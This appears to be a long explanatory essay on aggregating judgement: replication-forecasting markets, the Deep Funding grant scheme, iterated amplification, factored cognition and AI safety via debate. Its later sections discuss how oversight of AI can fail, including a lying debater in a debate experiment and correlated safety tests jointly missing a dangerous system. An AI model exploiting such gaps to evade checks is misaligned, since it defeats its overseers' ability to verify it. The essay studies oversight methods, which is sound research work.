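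In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people and programs trade together. They trained simple trading agents on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. In 2023, 97 researchers took part in 12-hour markets on 30 SCORE studies. When the agents traded alone, final prices were between 0.61 and 0.76 for every study, so they predicted that all 30 would replicate and were right 17 times. The hybrid markets of people and agents were right 16 times.

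The hybrid markets' prices were somewhat closer to the outcomes than the agent-only markets' prices, with an average error of 0.45 compared with 0.47. A constant forecast of 50% would have an average error of 0.50. In the three fields where the researchers also ran markets with only people, the average error was 0.44 for the people, 0.45 for the hybrids and 0.48 for the agents. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets generally match or beat agent-only markets, but with five studies per field, the results give little reason to add agents to a market of people.

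The SCORE systems and these agents are old by the standards of AI, and a later competition gives a more recent picture. The Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge in 2025 and scored entries by their average squared error. A forecast of 50% for every claim scores 0.25, and lower is better. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares each team's best model in all three rounds:

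| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, after the teams received the first round's outcomes as extra training data. The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The models still ranked these claims fairly well, but their probabilities were less accurate, and claims given a very high probability of replicating did so much less often than forecast. One likely reason is that 46% of the third-round claims replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds, so models trained on those rounds overestimated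 the success rate. The sample of 41 claims was also small.

These results slightly overstate how well the teams did, because choosing each team's best model after the outcomes are known favours lucky entries. Before the final round, the Center for Open Science wrote that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable answer to the shortage of research evaluation. The field as a whole has not reached that standard, since seven of the 15 teams failed to beat 0.25 in that round.

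### Thicke's objection and Hanson's reply

Some critics doubt that prediction markets belong in science even if their forecasts are accurate. Michael Thicke argued in *Prediction Markets for Science* (2017) that biased peer review and unjustified consensus are real problems, but that markets could make matters worse. A market needs a question with a definite answer, and rewording a scientific question to meet that requirement can subtly change its meaning. Thicke also worried that large trading profits could damage existing scientific institutions and ways of funding research.

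Hanson replied in *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection* that Thicke was measuring markets against an ideal. A market with a flawed question may still be more informative than existing alternatives, such as a journal's reputation or the opinion of two referees.

The reply works well when a market is one more source of information, as in SCORE, and less well when the market would replace something. Other critics, whom Hanson quotes in *More Prediction Market Criticism*, point out that peer reviewers give reasons and help authors improve their work, which a price cannot do. They accept that how serious the problem is depends on whether markets replace peer review or supplement it. A funder might pay for a replication after seeing a price of 0.30, but the original authors could not learn from that price which part of their study to fix. The repliCATS procedure avoids some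 of this difficulty because participants write down their reasons.

### Whether one replication settles the question

Thicke's point about wording applies to SCORE. Traders forecast whether a new study would find a statistically significant effect in the original direction, which is not quite the same as whether the original claim is true. Tyner and colleagues judged the replications by 13 measures of success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so a forecast could be right by one measure and wrong by another. Some measures compare the size of the new effect with that of the original, while the most lenient pools the old and new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself.

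A replication can also miss a real effect. The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, but the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A study needs about 330 people to have a 99.6% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.25. With the same 330 people, it would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 44% of the time. A failed replication is therefore good evidence that the original estimate was too large, but weaker evidence that there is no effect.

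Replicators may also change something important without realising it. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. If the results differ, researchers can reasonably disagree about whether the second study tested the same claim.

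Errors in the replications also affect the forecasters' scores. Suppose that one replication in ten gives the wrong answer about the underlying claim, regardless of what the forecasters predicted. Forecasters who knew the truth about every claim would score only 90%, and a measured accuracy of 73% would correspond to about 79% on the claims themselves. But if the forecasters and the replicators share a mistaken idea of how to test a claim, the measured accuracy is too high. Repeating the same replication several times would reduce the random errors, at several times the cost, but would not remove a mistake in the design.

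## Dividing open-source grants from a small sample of jury verdicts

Deep Funding is a scheme that uses a few hundred expert comparisons to divide grants among thousands of open-source software projects. It began in the community around Ethereum, a blockchain platform that relies on code from many separate groups. A grant committee could study only a few of these projects properly. Unlike the forecasts in SCORE, a proposed share of the money can be checked only against expert opinion.

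Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calls the underlying principle *distilled human judgement*. Anyone may submit a model that calculates a proposed share of the funding for every project. A jury examines a random sample of projects, and the models that come closest to its verdicts determine the other shares. As in Van Nostrand's trial, entrants do not know which cases the jury will examine. Buterin committed more than $170,000 to the first pilot, in 2025, which covered about 4,300 code repositories.

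### From comparisons to payments

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe the software as a graph. Ethereum is at the top, with core repositories such as the programming language Solidity below it, and each core repository has its own dependencies, the packages it needs to work. Each link's weight is a share of the credit, and the weights of the links below any point add up to 1. Each core repository also has an *originality score*, the share of its credit that belongs to its own work. Yeung and colleagues suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is built on Chromium, and 0.8 for Solidity, whose developers try to avoid dependencies.

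It is hard to say what percentage of the credit for Ethereum's success one repository deserves, so the organisers show jurors two repositories at a time and ask which matters more, and how many times more. An entrant's weights also imply a multiple for each pair. The contest's loss function scores entries by taking the logarithm of both multiples and averaging the squared differences, as duemelin, an entrant, explains in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. Because of the logarithms, a model gets the same penalty for doubling the jury's multiple as for halving it.

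Suppose that jurors compare a compiler, a library and a testing tool, and that two models propose weights for them:

| | Jury | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed weights | | 60%, 30%, 10% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Compiler relative to library | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Library relative to testing tool | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Compiler relative to testing tool | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average squared error | | 0.23 | 0.67 |

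The errors use base-2 logarithms, so an error of 1 means the model was off by a factor of two. Model X wins, and if $100,000 were divided according to its weights, the compiler would receive $60,000. If the compiler's originality score is 0.8, its developers would keep $48,000 and the other $12,000 would go to its dependencies.

### How far the jurors agreed

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. When two jurors compared the same pair of core repositories, they chose the same one 63% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%. They agreed 89% of the time on dependencies, which vary much more in importance. If jurors judge independently and are all equally likely to side with the prevailing view, each does so about 75% of the time on core repositories and 94% on dependencies. Even a model that always predicted the prevailing view would then be wrong about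 a quarter of individual verdicts on core repositories. These estimates are rough because they come from only 60 pairs of core repositories and 28 pairs of dependencies.

The median time was 2.8 minutes for core repositories and 1.3 minutes for dependencies. Jurors who took longer did not give noticeably better answers. This is weak evidence, because the times include typing and there were no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, but it gives organisers some reason to ask for more comparisons instead of slower ones.

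The multiples were less reliable than the choices. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median multiple jurors gave was 5, while the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median of 1.8. The weights that duemelin found to fit 374 of the comparisons most closely still had an average squared error of 4.22 in natural logarithms, which means they typically missed the jurors' multiples by a factor of about eight.

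A single extreme answer can move a lot of money. Suppose a fourth juror in the example says that the compiler matters 64 times as much as the testing tool. The weights that minimise the squared error across all four comparisons then raise the compiler's share of the money from 57% to 73% and cut the testing tool's from 14% to 6%. In the real data, one juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a programming tool. According to Niemerg, Solidity ended up with about a quarter of all the funding once the comparisons were combined, and the juror could not see this in the app.

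The market version of Deep Funding uses *Huber loss*, which squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size. With a threshold of one doubling, it would give the compiler 64% in the example. But David Gasquez, a leading contest entrant, notes on a page also titled *Deep Funding* that in the pilot, Huber loss gave 30% to the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum, and jurors found weights that large unreasonable. He adds that the choice of formula greatly affects what projects receive, and that there is no settled process for choosing one.

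### Models fitted to a few hundred verdicts

In the trial run of late 2025, jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 repositories. Thirty models competed, and the winner's weights set each repository's share of the money, according to the organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. With so little data, entrants could easily mistake one juror's quirks for a general pattern. One entrant's neural network reached the top ten on the provisional leaderboard but earned no points on the final hidden data. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes how another team, Omniacs.DAO, came sixth after deliberately fitting its entry to the public leaderboard. The team explained that the datasets, jurors, scoring and deadlines had kept changing, and that the leaderboard was the only fairly stable guide.

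More encouragingly, a reviewer of the entries noted that Gasquez had ranked very highly by having a committee of language models imitate the jurors, even without using the training data.

Entrants in the 2026 contest had to produce many more weights from even less jury data. Dividing credit among the dependencies of 83 repositories took 3,677 weights, and the public jury data covered only 162 of them, in three repositories. The author of one entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* tested how well a model trained on these three would predict weights it hadn't seen. Its average error was 0.0029 when the author hid some weights within the repositories, but 0.0151 when the author hid a whole repository, which is closer to the real task.

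The leaderboard scored only the three public repositories. About a week before the contest ended, the organisers released the jury's weights for them and extended the deadline. One entrant, James, who had led with an error of 0.164, complained that anyone could now get a perfect score. Another, bobs, pasted in the jury's weights and scored 0.0000 with three quite different models. A third, Ash, used the weights to write language-model prompts that included the approximate share some dependencies should get. Ash's error fell from 0.360 to 0.075, although the new entry left the predictions for the other 80 repositories unchanged.

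Most entries were also nearly the same. bobs found that past submissions typically correlated at about 0.99 with one another on the weights without public jury data. A contest among dozens of such models adds little to using one, because they share most of their errors. bobs built three models to differ, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.66, but could not tell which was closest to the jury.

A separate contest covered the shares of 98 core repositories. In June 2026 the organisers released 171 comparisons covering 59 of them. Ash found that a Huber fit to these comparisons almost exactly reproduced the jury's published weights, but Ash had to guess the weights of the other 39 repositories. Ash's three final entries gave those 39 between 18.9% and 24.5% of the total, a difference of almost $20,000 in a $350,000 round.

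Entrants could not fill the gaps by counting how many projects depend on each repository. Anas, who entered both contests, found a correlation of −0.13 between a standard measure of centrality in the dependency graph and the jury's weights. Jurors gave the most credit to specifications and to the programs that run the Ethereum network, and little other software depends on those. The jurors therefore supplied information that the graph lacks.

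Models can do better when they have more past results to learn from. In 2025 the grants platform Gitcoin gave entrants 36 hours to predict how a $1.5 million funding round would be divided. The best of 11 models had a typical error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. Entrants could use data on earlier rounds, and the final results covered every project. But the round followed its usual funding process, so the contest did not test whether models can predict expert verdicts.

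### Trading on the jury's verdicts

The organisers also used the jury's comparisons to settle a prediction market. A token for a core repository pays out the weight the jury gives that repository, so the token's price is a forecast of the weight. In a contest, someone can submit many slightly different models and win a prize with whichever happens to score best. Yeung and colleagues argue that a market discourages this because traders have to bet money on their opinions. Traders can also concentrate on the projects they know.

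For originality scores and dependencies, the jury examines only some repositories, and only the tokens for those repositories pay out. The prices should still be informative for the rest if the jury chooses at random, because whether a repository is chosen is then unrelated to its likely score. But the proposal also has jurors evaluate repositories with volatile prices and lets people pay for an evaluation, which makes the jury's choices easier to predict.

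Yeung and colleagues also expect prices to be less noisy than the jury. Traders who don't know who the jurors are cannot trade on an individual juror's biases, so they have to estimate the project's real value. Keeping jurors anonymous does not help with biases that nearly all jurors share, such as the tendency to exaggerate differences.

In the trial run, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that traders could always buy and sell, and got about $38,000 back. In their update, they count the $6,000 difference as the cost of the information. The profits suggest that some traders could anticipate the jury, but Gasquez warns that entering early matters more in this market than having a good model.

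The organisers then set aside $350,000 for a round within GG24, Gitcoin's 24th series of grants. They kept 44 repositories from the trial and used the winning 2025 model to pick 80 of 201 new candidates, of which 53 met the round's rules. Adding Deep Funding's own repository brought the total to 98. The winning model also set the opening market prices. By the time of the update, the organisers had about 500 evaluations from 50 people, but trades totalled only $1,500. The organisers planned to settle the markets and set the payments at the end of the next series, GG25.

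The organisers argue that a project will lose money to better-informed traders if it buys its own tokens to inflate its share. With so little trading, that protection may be weak. Suppose a repository is due $35,000 and its true originality score is 80%, so $7,000 should go to its dependencies. If its developers push the price to 100%, they keep the $7,000 and lose at most 20 cents on each token they bought. They profit if they hold fewer than 35,000 tokens, unless other traders push the price back down or the organisers use the jury's score instead.

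### Showing AI suggestions to the jury

Niemerg built the new jurors' app, Verdict, in late 2025. For each pair of core repositories, it shows AI-written summaries and an AI recommendation with a winner, a multiple and an explanation. Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature. They could skip comparisons they did not feel qualified to make.

Dependencies had been a bigger problem. In the original app, maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, had to compare vital libraries with trivial formatting packages. Niemerg had an AI system remove irrelevant packages and estimate weights for the rest. Maintainers now see these weights in a table and correct the ones they disagree with. A maintainer with 70 dependencies might change four to seven of them.

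This saves a lot of expert time, but it weakens the jury's role as a check on AI. The pairwise recommendations relied on weights from Gasquez, who had also entered the contests, and Niemerg told the model to disagree with those weights less than 10% of the time. The estimated dependency weights also served as the market's opening prices. If market prices later match the jury's verdicts, this could be because both started from the same AI estimate.

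One entrant, Anas, reasoned that most jurors would probably edit only a few of the pre-filled values, and so based an entry mainly on the public file of AI weights. On the three public repositories, the original AI weights had a total absolute error of 1.037, equivalent to moving about 17% of each repository's credit from some dependencies to others. The maintainers were therefore not simply accepting the suggestions, but this does not show what they would have answered without them. The organisers could find out by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors and comparing the two groups' answers.

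### Finding willing experts

Jurors remained scarce even with a better app. After about three months, Verdict had roughly 50 logins, and about 20 people had completed the whole process. Most of the data came from people the organisers contacted personally, and almost all the dependency data came from sessions where the programme's lead, Devansh Mehta, joined a maintainer in person or on a call. Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main constraint and recommended funding a project only if someone associated with it completes an evaluation. This would bring in knowledgeable people, but they would be judging projects that compete with their own for the same money.

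The organisers set up a committee of three, including Mehta, to filter out careless answers by accepting only comparisons with well-explained reasons. In their update, they acknowledge that this gives the committee significant power and ask for suggestions on how to design it. They also considered asking jurors only which repository matters more. They kept the multiples because they feared that simple choices would spread the money too evenly and reward developers for splitting one project into several repositories.

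Gasquez suggests settling the markets with a few well-tested pairs instead of deriving a weight for every project from sparse data. He also asks why the organisers need a market if they collect enough comparisons to link every project, since they could then calculate the payments directly. The 98 core repositories form 4,753 possible pairs, but a direct calculation needs only enough of them to connect the projects and average out the jurors' errors. The case for using models is stronger for the thousands of dependencies, where the organisers have found it hardest to get verdicts.

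## Iterated amplification and the splitting of hard questions

In Deep Funding, jurors who could not say what share of the credit a repository deserved could still compare two repositories in a few minutes. Iterated amplification takes this further by splitting a question repeatedly until each piece is small enough for one person to answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training AI systems to do work that is "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A person can't do such work alone or reliably grade a system that does it.

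### The loop and its limit

One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person, H, might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. H gives each question to a separate copy of a model, X, then reads the answers and chooses a design. This is the amplification step. In the distillation step, X learns to give the same final answer without H's help. The full training process has four parts, which run at the same time:

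1. H answers a sample of questions with help from copies of X, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place on a much larger set of questions, with copies of X still answering the subquestions.
4. X trains on the resulting questions and final answers, and the improved X then answers the subquestions in parts 1 and 3.

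H′ saves expert time because H only has to demonstrate splitting questions and combining answers often enough for H′ to learn to do both.

At the start, X answers at random, so H can settle only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then settle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. X has to learn what makes an answer good from H's decisions, since nobody gives it a definition. For example, it learns how much disruption during construction H will accept for a cheaper line.

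Researchers call the ideal version of this process *HCH*, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers every subquestion exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. This forms an unlimited tree of people who consult one another.

In *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation Ought asks readers to imagine that they have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. One layer of copies provides about 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the total is about 2,500 hours, and a third layer brings it to about 250,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. Ought uses the term *factored cognition* for reasoning broken down in this way into many small, mostly independent tasks.

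No organisation could run a very deep tree directly. Distillation is supposed to make it practical by training the model to reproduce one more layer of the tree in each round. If X gives the answers a three-layer tree would give, H consulting X is equivalent to a four-layer tree.

### Five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, X received a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 moves. The program halved the problem. To find an item's position after 12 moves, it asked for the position after six, then for the position six moves on from there. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a network.

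The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks in only modestly more training steps than a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task to the program that split the questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of true answers. If people had supplied the examples, amplification would have needed hundreds of times fewer of them. It used about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own training answers.

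The experiments showed that a model can learn reliably from answers it helped to produce, even though those answers keep changing as it improves. But the researchers chose tasks with a known way to split them, and they acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split real problems.

### Tests with people

Ought began testing that with human participants. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people, who mostly worked together on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It called the sessions exploratory and used them mainly to improve its methods.

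In the same year, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player had ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players spent 48 hours in total on 40 puzzles and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The comparison is not rigorous, since the players were new to the format and 15 of the puzzles got no more than 50 minutes of work.

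One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times, they found ten pages of notes and spent the whole ten minutes reading. In the longest chain, a one-line bug remained after all 41 players had taken their turns.

A later experiment by Ought (2020), *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, measured how well people can judge an argument when each sees only part of it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated the probability that its conclusion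 was true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it judged about 69% of the claims correctly. But Ought chose the scoring settings after seeing the results. A step passed if roughly the lowest of seven or eight judges' estimates was above 23%. Using the median estimate and a threshold of 75% would have reduced the accuracy to 55%, barely better than the 51% from rejecting every claim.

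Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review shows that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this information was scattered and hard to fit into a short rebuttal. A judge who saw only the quotations could reasonably conclude that the claim was true.

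### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied splitting to the task of summarising novels. This task is slow to supervise because a grader normally has to read the whole novel first. A program cut each book into short sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and continued until only one summary was left. At each step it also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so that it could follow the story.

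To train the model, people wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They only had to read the text being summarized in each step. The researchers estimated that collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

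The raters also gave the complete summaries much lower scores than people had given the individual steps. During training, people judged each summary only against the text that went into it, so they did not check for mistakes made at lower levels. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a character is asked for her hand in a dance. The model saw only a short passage and described this as a marriage proposal. Someone grading the next level would see the proposal in the input and have no reason to object to it in the output.

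The tree does make such mistakes easier to trace. A reader who doubts the proposal can follow it down through the lower-level summaries to the original passage without reading the rest of the novel.

GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they can summarise it without splitting the task, but the people who grade their summaries still have limited time to read.

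### Splitting for current models

Splitting a problem that a model can already solve in a single response may take more computation without improving the answer. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compares several methods on GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics problems. The model solved 33% of them when it answered immediately and 93% when it reasoned step by step in a single response. When it first planned a list of subtasks and then carried them out separately, it solved 92% and used about six times as much text as it did with step-by-step reasoning.

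Splitting can still help the person supervising. *How Far Are We?* (2026) compares language models with human experts on problems from mathematical modelling contests, where one report has to meet several requirements. An AI model divides each problem into a list of subtasks. Experts then check whether the list covers every requirement, and the researchers revise it until it does. Every report on a problem is graded against the same list, so the experts need to check the split only once.

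### How errors multiply

Suppose that a question splits into three, each part splits into three more, and this happens five times in all. The tree then ends in 3⁵ = 243 simple questions. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99²⁴³ ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. The tree also has 121 points where someone splits a question and combines the answers. If those steps have the same error rate, 364 steps must go right and the chance falls to 2.6%. For a 90% chance of a tree with no errors, the error rate would have to be about one in 3,500.

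An early experiment with GPT-3, described in EleutherAI's *factored cognition*, shows accuracy falling with depth in practice. The model worked out nested arithmetic expressions in a chain of steps, and calculated functions in which each value depended on two others one level down:

| Percentage correct | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, step by step | 66 | 39 | 17 |
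| Chain, answered directly | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Branching tree, split up | 22 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Branching tree, answered directly | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Splitting questions did better than answering them directly at every depth, but its accuracy fell quickly as depth increased, especially with branching. Some failures were clerical. In 46% of the three-level chains, the model left out a step or wrote something unreadable, often because of unbalanced brackets.

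Some trees can give a useful result even when some of their answers are wrong. If the 243 questions are cost estimates for parts of a transit system, a few small mistakes will barely change the total. But a single wrong step can invalidate a proof, and under Ought's rule a single weak step is enough to reject a claim.

One remedy is to ask several copies and take the majority answer. With three independent copies and a 1% error rate, the chance that at least two are wrong is

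3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three copies of the model vote on every step in the tree, the chance that all 364 steps are right rises from 2.6% to about 90%, for three times the work. But copies of the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If half of the errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong, voting raises the chance to only about 16%, and adding more copies hardly helps.

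Another remedy is to check each step. If a checker finds 90% of the errors and someone then corrects them, the chance of an error-free tree rises to 69%. Formal proofs can have a huge number of steps because a computer can check each one reliably. People with ten minutes each are much less dependable, as the bug in the 41-player relay shows. Debate reduces the checking needed, since the two opponents direct the judge to one disputed branch of the tree. But an argument can be so long and tangled that neither the debaters nor the judge can find the mistake in it.

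Random audits of individual steps provide little reassurance about a deep tree. If an expert checks 100 steps and finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, and at that rate a tree of 364 steps would almost always contain an error. Showing that the rate is below one in 3,500 would take more than 10,000 checks without an error. When an expert can judge the final answer, auditing a sample of final answers is therefore much more informative.

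### Judgements that may not survive splitting

Voting and checking only help if the right answers to the parts lead to the right answer to the whole. The main objection to amplification is that some questions don't work this way. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which small details gradually reveal one character's love or resentment. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a major theme. Every chapter summary can then be good by its own standard while the final summary misses the theme. Ought found something similar in a film review that described a woman's run of bad luck. The paragraph made the film sound good, although no single sentence in it did.

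The problem also arises in deciding whether an AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research behind such decisions. They argue that the agents' findings could all be correct and still add up to a badly wrong conclusion, because the uncertainties in those findings are related.

For example, suppose a dangerous system has to get past five tests, each of which would miss it 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But if all five rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, that chance rises to about 5%, or 5,000 times as high. Each test can still have an overall miss rate of 10%, so a helper who studies one test and reports that figure has made no mistake. Someone has to look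 at the tests together to notice the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing schemes for splitting up such evaluations may fail because they have no good way of combining related evidence.

The combining step can also go wrong in simpler ways. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, imagine an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group. It has three harmless subtasks: asking a person for their preferences, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and booking a table. If it combines them badly, it may book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits the whole group.

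Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting hard questions doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even slightly better than one, the model can learn from the improvement. They add that the copies can work one after another, so a problem doesn't have to divide into parts that can be solved at the same time, and that human organisations often achieve far more than individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a single model would not have.

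These points are persuasive for work that resembles what organisations already do. But members of a real team usually know what the whole project is for, as Goldhaber and Evans point out, whereas factored cognition asks people to solve pieces without knowing the wider context. Even a small improvement is not guaranteed. If chapter summaries leave out a novel's theme, someone working from them may do worse than someone who has read the book.

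Critics of HCH add that bad ideas can spread even when the helpers mean well. In a very large tree, some helpers will give answers that are wrong but convincing. The people above them have little time and may pass these answers on, so the answers that reach the top may be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate.

Giving helpers more context reduces the risk of missing something, but makes each piece harder to do and to check. Mai and colleagues recommend subtasks about as hard as a human-level judge can handle, because smaller ones leave more of the difficulty to the combining step. They also suggest restricting how a model can combine the parts, and showing the judge a summary of the complete solution. They have not tested these ideas. Wu and colleagues suggest letting a model learn how to divide a book, though they doubt this would solve every problem.

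*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes leaving the task whole and instead dividing the supervision by area of expertise. The method uses *complementary labels*, which identify an answer as wrong without giving the right one. For example, a heart specialist might not be able to diagnose a patient but could rule out heart disease. Several specialists could rule out different answers without any of them needing to understand the whole case.

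### Imperfect copies

Distillation raises a separate problem, because the trained model may not copy the assisted answers perfectly. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the assisted process it was learning from. This mattered little on simple tasks, where X could eventually become very accurate, but it could matter more when answers are harder to learn. Suppose X reproduces a correct assisted answer 98% of the time, and each new assisted answer depends on three answers from the previous version of X. If any mistake makes the result wrong, accuracy falls over five rounds from 98% to 92%, 77%, 45% and 9%.

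H′ can also be a poor copy of H. It learns how H responds to the subanswers that X gives now, but these change as X improves. If X begins to make a new kind of convincing mistake, H′ may have no examples of how H would deal with it. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep updating H′ with new examples throughout training, so the expert has to stay involved.

Distillation also removes the record of how the answer came about. The trained model may solve the problem in a completely different way from the person who split it up, so a reader can't trace a doubtful claim back through the tree of subquestions.

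Wu and colleagues kept their tree and did not try to train a model to summarise a book in one step. They still had trouble training a model on its own output. Whenever the model's lower-level summaries changed, the model received text at the higher levels unlike anything it had trained on. Training on the whole tree produced no better book summaries than training on just the first branch, and the last model they trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

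## Debate as a way to check one step of a long argument

Amplification requires an answer to every question in the tree, but in debate the judge settles only the branch that two AI debaters dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate*.

Both debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. They can also give the same answer, so neither debater has to defend a false one.

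Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins. The judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each statement has to answer the one before it. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

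A debate follows a single path through all the possible arguments. This path is good evidence about the rest only if both debaters have chosen their strongest moves. Similarly, an amateur Go player can't evaluate professional moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner was probably the better player. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test.

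"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one, because lying is easier without that commitment. The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, however, so these debates were much easier to judge than arguments in words.

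### What an adviser or an opponent adds

To estimate how far debate could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program. "Fast" here means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Complexity theorists sort questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them, and the classes in this comparison depend on who helps the judge:

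| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can answer quickly alone | P |
| One adviser | Those where a "yes" comes with evidence the judge can check quickly | NP |
| Two opponents | Those a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

A large sudoku puzzle shows what one adviser adds. Filling in the grid may be very hard, but anyone can check a completed one. It is harder to show that the first player in a long board game can force a win. An adviser can name a good opening move, but the judge also needs to know that it works against every reply, and that the first player has a good answer to each of those. Two opponents can simply play the game, while the judge checks the rules and the final score. With one statement each, the judge J sides with Alice on question q under perfect play if

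∃x ∀y: J(q, x, y) = 1

This means Alice can make some statement x that wins no matter what statement y Bob makes in reply. Longer debates add more alternations of the same kind. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

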